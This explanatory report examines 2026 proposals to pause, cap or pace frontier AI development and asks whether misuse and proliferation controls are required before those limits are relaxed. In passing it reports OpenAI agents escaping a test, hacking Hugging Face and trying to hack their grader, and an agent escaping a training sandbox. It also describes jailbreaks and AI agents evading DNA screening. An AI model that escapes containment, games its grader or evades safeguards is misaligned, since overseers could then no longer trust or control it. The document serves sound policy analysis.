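# Misuse and Proliferation Controls as Preconditions for Relaxing Limits on AI Development

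## What limits on AI development are at issue, and what is a precondition?

A development limit is any rule or agreement that stops, caps or slows the building of more capable AI. During 2026, governments, legislators and AI companies began to propose such limits in earnest, and in a few cases to act on them. The limits concern frontier models, the few systems at or near the highest general capability of their day, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A precondition is a requirement that must be met before a limit is relaxed. The preconditions considered here are strong controls on misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to do serious harm, and on proliferation, meaning the spread of dangerous AI capability to more actors through theft, open release, copying or independent building.

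### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The first call for a limit to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March. Its signatories, more than 31,000 by now, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. A week later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the proposal did not cover AI research in general or products already on sale. No leading laboratory paused. *What's in a Pause?*, an essay from that autumn, says a quick pause was never likely to work, partly because nobody had the means to monitor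 or enforce it.

Three years later the pressure came from inside the companies. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, which had just disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of its code, called for a way to slow or pause development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, which then do the same. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among them. Pacing means deliberately slowing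 progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would require, but they did not ask for a pause or for pacing now. Some of them doubt that anyone should ever use those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks pacing might do more harm than good but that a plan is better than a panic. The statement gives no test for when to slow down or when to speed up again.

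### Six kinds of limit

"Slowing AI down" can mean several different rules. The bluntest is a full pause. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, describes a pause in which companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training new ones. The group treats this as a stopgap. Engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run the models, and companies could stockpile data for when training resumed.

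A ceiling on capability allows development up to a certain level. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed one on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, but the criticism has some merit, because a weak test for raising the ceiling would make it a weak limit.

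Capability is hard to measure, so many proposals would cap the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to count. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and to require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the cap would prohibit training another model on that scale. Other proposals are far more permissive. Of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four set a threshold for an outright ban, and these thresholds vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

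A computing threshold does not always limit development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Models above it count as posing systemic risk, but developers may still build them. Any fixed threshold also becomes weaker over time, because better algorithms and data produce more capability from the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well.

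Two other limits would restrict the use of computers, and of AI itself, to do AI research. The first caps the computing used for research. The AI Futures Project's version would have a company devote at least 70 percent of its computing to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The company would also have to publish nearly everything from the safety share. An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but the publication requirement would give the company little reason to label capability research as safety research, since it would fund the work alone and its competitors would share the benefit.

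The other is a waiting period, under which a model could help with AI research only some months after it finished training. The group suggests nine months. The rule would slow research only a little if progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one, but it would slow research a great deal if each generation is speeding up the next, which is what its proposers fear.

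Holds on release have already happened. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar. A hold on release differs from the other limits because it restricts the spread of a finished model and only indirectly restricts development of the next one. The company can still use the model internally to develop a successor, and someone could still steal it.

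Before officials lift a hold on release, testers can try the safeguards on the same model that will reach millions of users. Lifting a cap on training permits models that do not exist yet, so any claim that the controls will work on them is partly a forecast.

### Misuse, proliferation and loss of control

People want these limits for different reasons, including concerns about misuse, proliferation and loss of control. Loss of control means harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, which can happen without a malicious user. A single capability can raise all three concerns.

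According to Axios, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used programs for nearly two decades. If a criminal opened an account with such a model and used it to look for a way into a hospital's network, that would be misuse. The company running the model can guard against this by training it to refuse, filtering requests, checking users' identities and closing the criminal's account.

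It is proliferation when someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or when another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Whoever holds the weights may be able to undo the refusal training, as Holden Karnofsky pointed out in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. No one can cut off their access by closing an account.

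Loss of control does not require a criminal user or a stolen model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and nobody had asked them to attack a company.

Proliferation does damage only by increasing the dangers of misuse and loss of control, because more people have a capability they might abuse and more people run systems they might fail to control. Controls on misuse do little about loss of control. An identity check on customers, for example, doesn't help when a model misbehaves inside its maker's own test environment. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI, and they want a halt chiefly because of systems that could permanently disempower people. They add that a halt would also curb misuse, so people who care only about misuse might support it too. But those people would disagree with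 people chiefly worried about loss of control over when to end the halt.

### Necessary, continuing, and for whom to prove

That disagreement depends on the difference between a necessary and a sufficient condition. "Relax the limit only if the controls are in place" makes the controls necessary. The limit stays until they exist, and may stay even then, for instance because nobody has solved loss of control. "Relax the limit if the controls are in place" makes them sufficient, which amounts to a promise to relax the limit once they exist. Someone can consistently accept the first statement and reject the second.

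Public calls for limits tend to state necessary conditions for lifting them, not sufficient ones. In a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, more than 134,000 signatories call for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public buy-in. This wording doesn't commit them to lifting the prohibition once those conditions are met. Developers have reason to dislike this, because more necessary conditions can always be added, and a company can know what it would have to do to get the limit lifted only if there is a sufficient condition. One OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" vowed to resist "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates", in a comment reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

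A precondition can also be one-off or continuing. If it is one-off, someone checks the controls once and the limit ends for good, even if the controls later fail. If it is continuing, the limit comes back when the controls lapse. Controls do lapse, because users discover new jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to do what it would otherwise refuse) and attackers find new holes in a company's security. A continuing condition suits misuse fairly well, since a company can withdraw a service, but it suits proliferation much less well, since nobody can recall leaked weights. Limits may also be relaxed piecemeal. *What's in a Pause?* describes a scheme in which the rules for each type of system would loosen separately, as safety experts came to agree that its safety was assured enough.

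A precondition also shifts the burden of proof. Where no limit exists, an official who wants to stop a project has to show that it is dangerous. Under a precondition, the developer has to show that the protections work, and doubt counts against going ahead. The standard of proof determines how much doubt is acceptable. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which would hold developers to the standard that prosecutors must meet in criminal trials. The precedent in the letter's footnote, a principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", is a much lower bar, and a developer might meet it while falling far short of the signatories' standard.

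### The if-then commitment, reversed

Most existing safety policies at AI companies follow a different pattern, the if-then commitment, which Karnofsky set out in his Carnegie Endowment paper. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protection Y in place, and will delay release or further development if necessary. In his example, X is the ability to advise a would-be attacker on a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The model crosses what he calls a tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

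Y has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer who cannot do both should not even keep the model. Nobody can run the real experiment, so evaluators set easier tasks, such as questions about biology, and leave a margin for error by acting when a model comes close to the threshold.

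The precondition has two parts, a control on misuse and a control on proliferation. It can therefore require the same protections as an if-then commitment, but the default is different. An if-then commitment lets development go ahead until someone finds the dangerous capability, while a precondition keeps the limit in place until someone shows that the protection works. Both rules stop development if evaluators have found the capability and the protection is missing, and both allow it if the protection is demonstrably in place. They differ only when nobody has shown either that the danger exists or that the protection works.

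That case is common because tests of AI capability are often inconclusive. A model that seems harmless may do much better with different prompts, further training or extra tools, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. An if-then commitment fails when evaluators miss a dangerous capability, whereas a precondition fails when assessors overrate the protections. Even when a precondition works, it holds back models from the first day, including some that would have turned out to be harmless. Karnofsky saw the light burden of if-then commitments as a large part of their appeal, because people who expect the danger soon can expect protections soon, while people who think it will never arrive can expect to do little beyond testing.

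In 2024 he judged that even the best models were not close to his tripwire. By July 2026 the question was whether a company would acknowledge that it had reached one. OpenAI had pledged that if a model reached the risk level it calls "critical", it would pause development until it could build better controls. Nolan reported that several outside experts believed the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed that line, and that OpenAI had not at that point confirmed whether it had.

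## When do existing proposals say the limits may be lifted?

Nearly everyone who has proposed a limit on AI development has said something about when it should end. The conditions include a scientific consensus, an act of Congress, and a score that a company computes on its own code. Most of the conditions lack detail.

### Waiting until someone knows how to do it safely

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence sets the briefest conditions: public buy-in and a scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. It names nobody to judge whether either has been met. A survey of researchers might establish the consensus and an election the public buy-in, but a government that wanted to turn the statement into law would have to invent the procedure itself. The statement covers misuse only through the word "safely". Scientists could reasonably refuse to join the consensus because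 they expect criminals to obtain a perfectly obedient superintelligence, or because they worry only about a disobedient one.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, drafted a treaty that would halt AI development until it can proceed safely. The member countries would decide when that is. The treaty addresses proliferation by having inspectors track AI chips, but the chip rules are part of the halt, not a condition for ending it. If the countries lifted the whole agreement at once, chip monitoring would end when much more capable models became legal.

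The AI Futures Project has a similar aim in Plan A, the international deal at the centre of its AI 2040 scenarios. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland sets out the group's position that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, along the lines of either Plan A or the MIRI treaty. The purpose is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until "we know with high confidence" how to build it safely, which on this view requires knowing how to make superintelligent AI aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its makers intend. Lifland expects learning this to take many years, far longer than any American lead over China would last, so the group wants a deal.

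Plan B applies if the negotiations fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race whatever happens. The group would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The limit would end because proliferation control had failed and a rival was going to build the dangerous system anyway, whether or not anyone had solved the problem. A rule that kept the limit until proliferation was under control would require the limit to stay in place in the same situation.

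### Waiting for lawmakers

Two bills in the US Congress make the end of a limit depend on action by public bodies. One of them, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act of March 2026, would ban building new AI data centres until Congress had passed a list of protections. It would also bar exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws.

This sort of condition is easy to check, since anyone can look up whether Congress has passed a law. But the law may do very little, and a weak one that covered every item on the list would still end the moratorium. The opposite failure is at least as likely, with the moratorium continuing because Congress could not agree, however good the companies' protections had become. The export bar has its own condition for being lifted, since a foreign government could get chips by passing similar laws. The bar therefore controls proliferation and gives other governments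 a reason to pass such laws, but it doesn't have to be shown to work before American building resumes.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law. It would pause advanced AI development until a new agency had rules and a system for reviewing models. Protection against misuse or theft would depend on what the rules required and how strictly the reviewers applied them. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. It sets no condition for lifting that ban, so even a company that had solved alignment and made its models impossible to steal or abuse would need Congress to repeal the law. The bill therefore goes further than the October 2025 statement, whose signatories say what might change their minds.

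### OpenAI's thresholds

Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, would let a developer pass each of their capability thresholds only after "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted by Downes). Those safeguards could well include protection against misuse, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold, the only one they describe, should instead depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The two executives do not say where that threshold should be set, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

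A proposed limit on how capable AI becomes relative to people could rise in two ways. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman saying that the limit can increase with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow". The second way makes some sense for loss of control, since more capable people might supervise more capable machines. It makes less sense for misuse, because whatever makes people in general more capable will also make some would-be attackers more capable.

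Altman and Brockman present the limits as a way of keeping people in control of the future. OpenAI has some experience of the disadvantages of going first, because it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it). Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman use this experience to argue for shared rules, so that a cautious company does not fall behind.

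A week earlier, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had suggested how the rules might work. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should compare their models by a measure called perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Each company would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, restated the plan as a promise by each company not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

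The milestone concerns the behaviour of models, but it would also help somewhat with misuse. A company that can tell what its model is doing is more likely to notice when it is helping a customer hack a hospital. This benefit ends if someone steals the weights, because a thief has no reason to run the company's monitoring.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at every point it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. To score it, testers take text that it did not see in training and find the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. They then average −ln *p* over the whole text. The result is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss:

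loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. Testers measure the loss after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text.

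The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI scores its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The differences between scores look tiny. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of roughly 2.7). Models began to resolve open problems in mathematics when the loss had fallen to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

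Pachocki thinks a number like this can serve as a measure of intelligence because predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. He regards other training methods as mostly ways of using what the compressor has learned. The measure also weakens less over time than a computing cap, because a better pretraining algorithm lowers the loss even if it uses no extra computation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an employee of the evaluation organisation METR who prefers perplexity to computation for this reason.

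Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but he had three objections to basing a limit on loss. A Japanese news site summarises them in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

The main problem with a limit based on loss is that loss does not reflect the capability gained from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which also had nearly equal losses, scored 130, 133 and 140. Lower loss does not guarantee a more capable model either. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and an index of 137, while o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and an index of 149. A rule against models with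 a loss below 0.90 would have allowed o3 and stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker of the two.

Mowshowitz had drawn much the same lesson from OpenAI's graph before Kaplan replied. Pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later stages. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has again been improving a lot. A cap on loss would therefore have had very little effect in 2024 but might have a large effect now.

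Kaplan's second objection is that a company can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Under a cap, a company would want its model to look worse than it is. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a statistical study of 30 November 2026. A model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could still have any level of capability. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Outsiders also cannot compare the companies' numbers directly, because each company tests on its own private code. Kaplan thinks they can compare only the slopes of the curves.

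His last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to put their effort into reinforcement learning instead, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path." The Hugging Face incident gives this concern some support. The agents tried to hack the grader that was scoring them, as one would fear from systems that have learned to pursue a high score.

Ivanov also tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He used a linear regression on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to predict each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, and therefore the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. This was 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved as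 a group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov is not sure that it would hold for them. These models were also built without a cap on perplexity, so their developers had no special reason to neglect pretraining. Under a real cap, all the money and talent would go into whatever remained legal, and progress might well be faster than the estimate suggests. Even so, halving the pace could be worthwhile.

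Even with better statistics, an official could not tell from a loss of 0.76 whether a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, said of OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on it. The official could not judge the safeguards from the loss either, because testers measure it before the company has trained the model to refuse. Kaplan would use several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are better for detecting loss of control, but none of them measures how much a model would help an attacker or how hard it would be to steal.

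### Anthropic's terms

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes slowing AI development without halting it. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but his two reasons for slowing down are recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident, neither of which is about malicious users. The incident made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He would spend the extra time, ideally a year or two, on alignment.

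Amodei (2026) went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Under the five-part legislation the essay outlines, companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and licensed outsiders or government agencies would test the model. Embedded evaluators would check that companies did as they said. A waiting period would delay the use of a new model in AI research.

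The fifth part sets the condition for lifting limits. The government could block the training or deployment of a model that reached certain capability thresholds without "corresponding improvements in safety and security". "Security" here covers the protection of model weights, so this is one of the few proposals that require better proliferation controls before development continues. Amodei also treats protection against misuse as something developers can choose to do well or badly, because whether a criminal can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developers' safeguards and how they test them. It is hard to decide how much improvement would correspond to a given gain in capability. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects contested judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is not good enough to avoid them.

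A company that passed the federal test might still face other limits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to be stricter in most areas, and that he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. He also backs three chip bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, as part of his answer to the worry that China will catch up while American companies slow down.

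Anthropic has meanwhile put several limits on itself, which Amodei describes as experiments, not permanent commitments. One is a 14-day version of the waiting period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This limit ends when the time is up, without anyone having to show that a condition has been met.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that look for dangerous requests and answers. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei's main reasons, which Landymore quotes, are to guard the weights more securely and align the model better. He says that no particular security incident prompted the delay.

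Lifland estimates that the training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The delay makes more sense as a security measure, since it gives the company at least six weeks to fix its defences before there is a more valuable set of weights to steal.

### Where misuse and proliferation come in

The table compares the terms. Its last column separates what someone must show before a limit is relaxed from duties that apply regardless.

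| Proposal | Limit | What must be shown | Who decides | Misuse or proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban on superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety; strong public buy-in | Nobody named | Only implied by "safely" |
| MIRI draft treaty | Halt, with a cap on training runs | Development can proceed safely | The countries that join | Chip monitoring, as a duty during the halt |
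| AI 2040's Plan A | Negotiated international slowdown | High confidence in how to build dangerous AI safely | The governments in the deal | Not the focus of the test, which is chiefly alignment |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | No new AI data centres | Congress has passed listed protections | Congress | Export bar on chips, as a separate duty |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI; permanent ban on superintelligence | For the pause, agency rules and model reviews; for the ban, nothing would do | The agency for the pause; only Congress could repeal the ban | Depends on the agency's rules |
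| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Thresholds relative to human ability | Sufficient safeguards; for the first threshold, that people can monitor models | Not stated | Only implied by "safeguards" |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | Common limits based partly on perplexity | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour | Each company | Neither is part of the milestone |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower growth in capability | Models aligned and safeguarded | Companies, with outside evaluators confirming | Misuse named as a risk; export controls as a duty |
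| Amodei, November 2026 | Legal thresholds for training and deployment | Matching improvements in safety and security | Government | Security is part of the test; chip controls as a duty |
| Anthropic's own holds, November 2026 | No general release of new frontier models; delayed training of the next one | Better misuse classifiers for release; better weight security and alignment for training | Anthropic | Both named |

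Most of these conditions concern alignment and monitoring. The significant exception is Anthropic's two holds, which explicitly depend on controls against misuse and theft. Amodei's legislative outline would also make security part of a legal test. Other proposals cover misuse only through broad words such as "safely" or "safeguards", which could be read to require strict controls or none at all. Proliferation appears mainly in rules about chips, which apply whether or not anyone is asking to build a more capable model.

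One reason is that the people who want limits mostly fear loss of control. Another is that an outsider cannot misuse a model without access to it, so it is natural to attach conditions about misuse to release rather than training. But the weights can be stolen as soon as the company has trained the model, so security that is ready only by the release may come too late. Anthropic's training delay is the only limit in the table that a company has already imposed on itself because of the risk of theft.

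Even there, Anthropic has published no score that its classifiers must reach, and Amodei says only that the training delay may be extended. Anthropic will judge for itself when both are good enough. None of the companies' terms depend on how much harm AI is doing. Amodei would have companies disclose serious incidents, but a rise or fall in attacks would not by itself determine whether a limit stays in place.

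## What would count as strong control of misuse?

Whether Anthropic's classifiers are good enough to end its hold on releases depends on whom they have to stop. A threat model specifies who these attackers are, what skill and money they have, and what harm they want to do. A filter that stops a curious teenager may do nothing against a funded team of chemists, so calling a control "strong" means little without specifying the attacker.

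Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) deals with two kinds of attacker. The first is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The second is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that wants to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The first attacker may give up after a few refusals, but the team can pay people to look for a jailbreak full time.

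Whether control counts as strong also depends on the size of the harms it covers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria for deciding when a model gives material help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it covers any scenario with 100 or more casualties. A developer that counted only pandemics as catastrophic could truthfully report that it had controlled catastrophic misuse even if its model had helped someone kill several hundred people.

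### From sign-up to the laboratory

The first of several safeguards against misuse of a company's model is control over who gets an account. Companies can check customers' identities and reserve risky abilities for people they have vetted. Anthropic, for example, has an invite-only verification programme for life scientists, according to the website IntuitionLabs. Tiered access lets a company be strict with the public without shutting out people who develop vaccines. It doesn't stop a vetted person who turns malicious, or a criminal who takes over a vetted person's account.

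The next control is training the model to refuse. Benchmarks such as *BioTIER* (2026), which covers biology, measure how well this works. But jailbreaks can defeat even a well-trained model's refusals.

Developers therefore add filters, such as the misuse classifiers that Anthropic is trying to improve. Filtering is difficult in biology because the same question can come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. It launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. IntuitionLabs reports that blocked requests go to a model that is weaker in biology, and that an August update reduced these diversions by about 85 percent. That figure doesn't show whether the filter now also misses more dangerous requests, and judging a filter requires knowing both how often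 it blocks legitimate requests and how often it misses dangerous ones.

Some harmful projects look innocent when each question is viewed alone, so the company monitors for patterns across many conversations and accounts. When it finds one, it has to close the accounts, repair the weakness and, where necessary, tell the authorities. Anthropic (2026) described doing this in the misuse cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company also has to respond quickly, because a ban does little good if the attacker already has the answer.

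The remaining defences lie outside the company. Someone who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would normally have to order DNA, and suppliers can check the customer and compare the order with the sequences of known pathogens. This screening works whichever model the attacker used. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of layered defences, reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert on tasks that included evading such screening. An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards may therefore be able to use the same model to help get past the DNA supplier's checks.

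### When the layers fail together

The strength of several layers depends heavily on whether they fail for the same reasons. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that three layers miss 20, 10 and 30 percent of attempts. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

Now suppose that 2 percent of attempts exploit a weakness that defeats all three layers, while the other 98 percent face the layers as before:

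0.02 + 0.98 × 0.006 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percent.

Of 10,000 attempts, 60 get through if the layers are independent and about 260 if they share the weakness. Someone who tested each layer separately and multiplied the results would report 60.

Improving the layers would help less than reducing the weakness they share. Halving all three miss rates would reduce the 260 to about 210, while halving the shared weakness alone would reduce it to about 160.

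Attackers can also try again, so a success rate per attempt is not much use unless you know how many attempts an attacker gets. At a success rate of 0.6 percent per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company permanently bans them after ten attempts, the chance is about 6 percent.

Several layers of Anthropic's controls have failed at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, drawing on the company's August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A flag intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.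 Vetting was also weak because Anthropic left it to outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even the less capable of the two attackers in its policy.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to make a model misbehave. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

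This is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's requests would then have been among the 378. If exactly one of those transcripts was malicious, the random sample had a 92 percent chance of missing it. The review also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed.

### What the companies require of themselves

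The frontier companies' safety frameworks broadly follow the if-then pattern, with different thresholds and protections. Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that, against the science graduate, the company commits to at least its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters, access controls and security measures. For the industry, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

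The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends is wider for well-funded attackers. It recommends protections strong enough that even attackers with ample money and staff would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of dangerous uses, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

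Anthropic has also changed this threshold. The Next Web reports that it used to cover models that could "significantly help" such attackers and now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, though this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, so the model would probably have met the old threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but a law that used a company's thresholds would let the company decide when the law applied.

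OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two capability levels. According to OpenAI's announcement of the revision, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the changes, quotes the High threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model meets if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

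Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. The misuse levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that an internal body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind deploys a model broadly. It also reports that the company admits some of its monitoring tools are still in development.

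| Company and threshold | Danger | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | At least ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replaces scarce experts for a well-funded team | At least ASL-3 protections, over more kinds of use |
| OpenAI, High | Amplifies existing routes to severe harm; in biology, helps novices make known threats | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
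| OpenAI, Critical | Opens unprecedented routes to severe harm | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Heightened risk of severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | An approved safety case before broad deployment |

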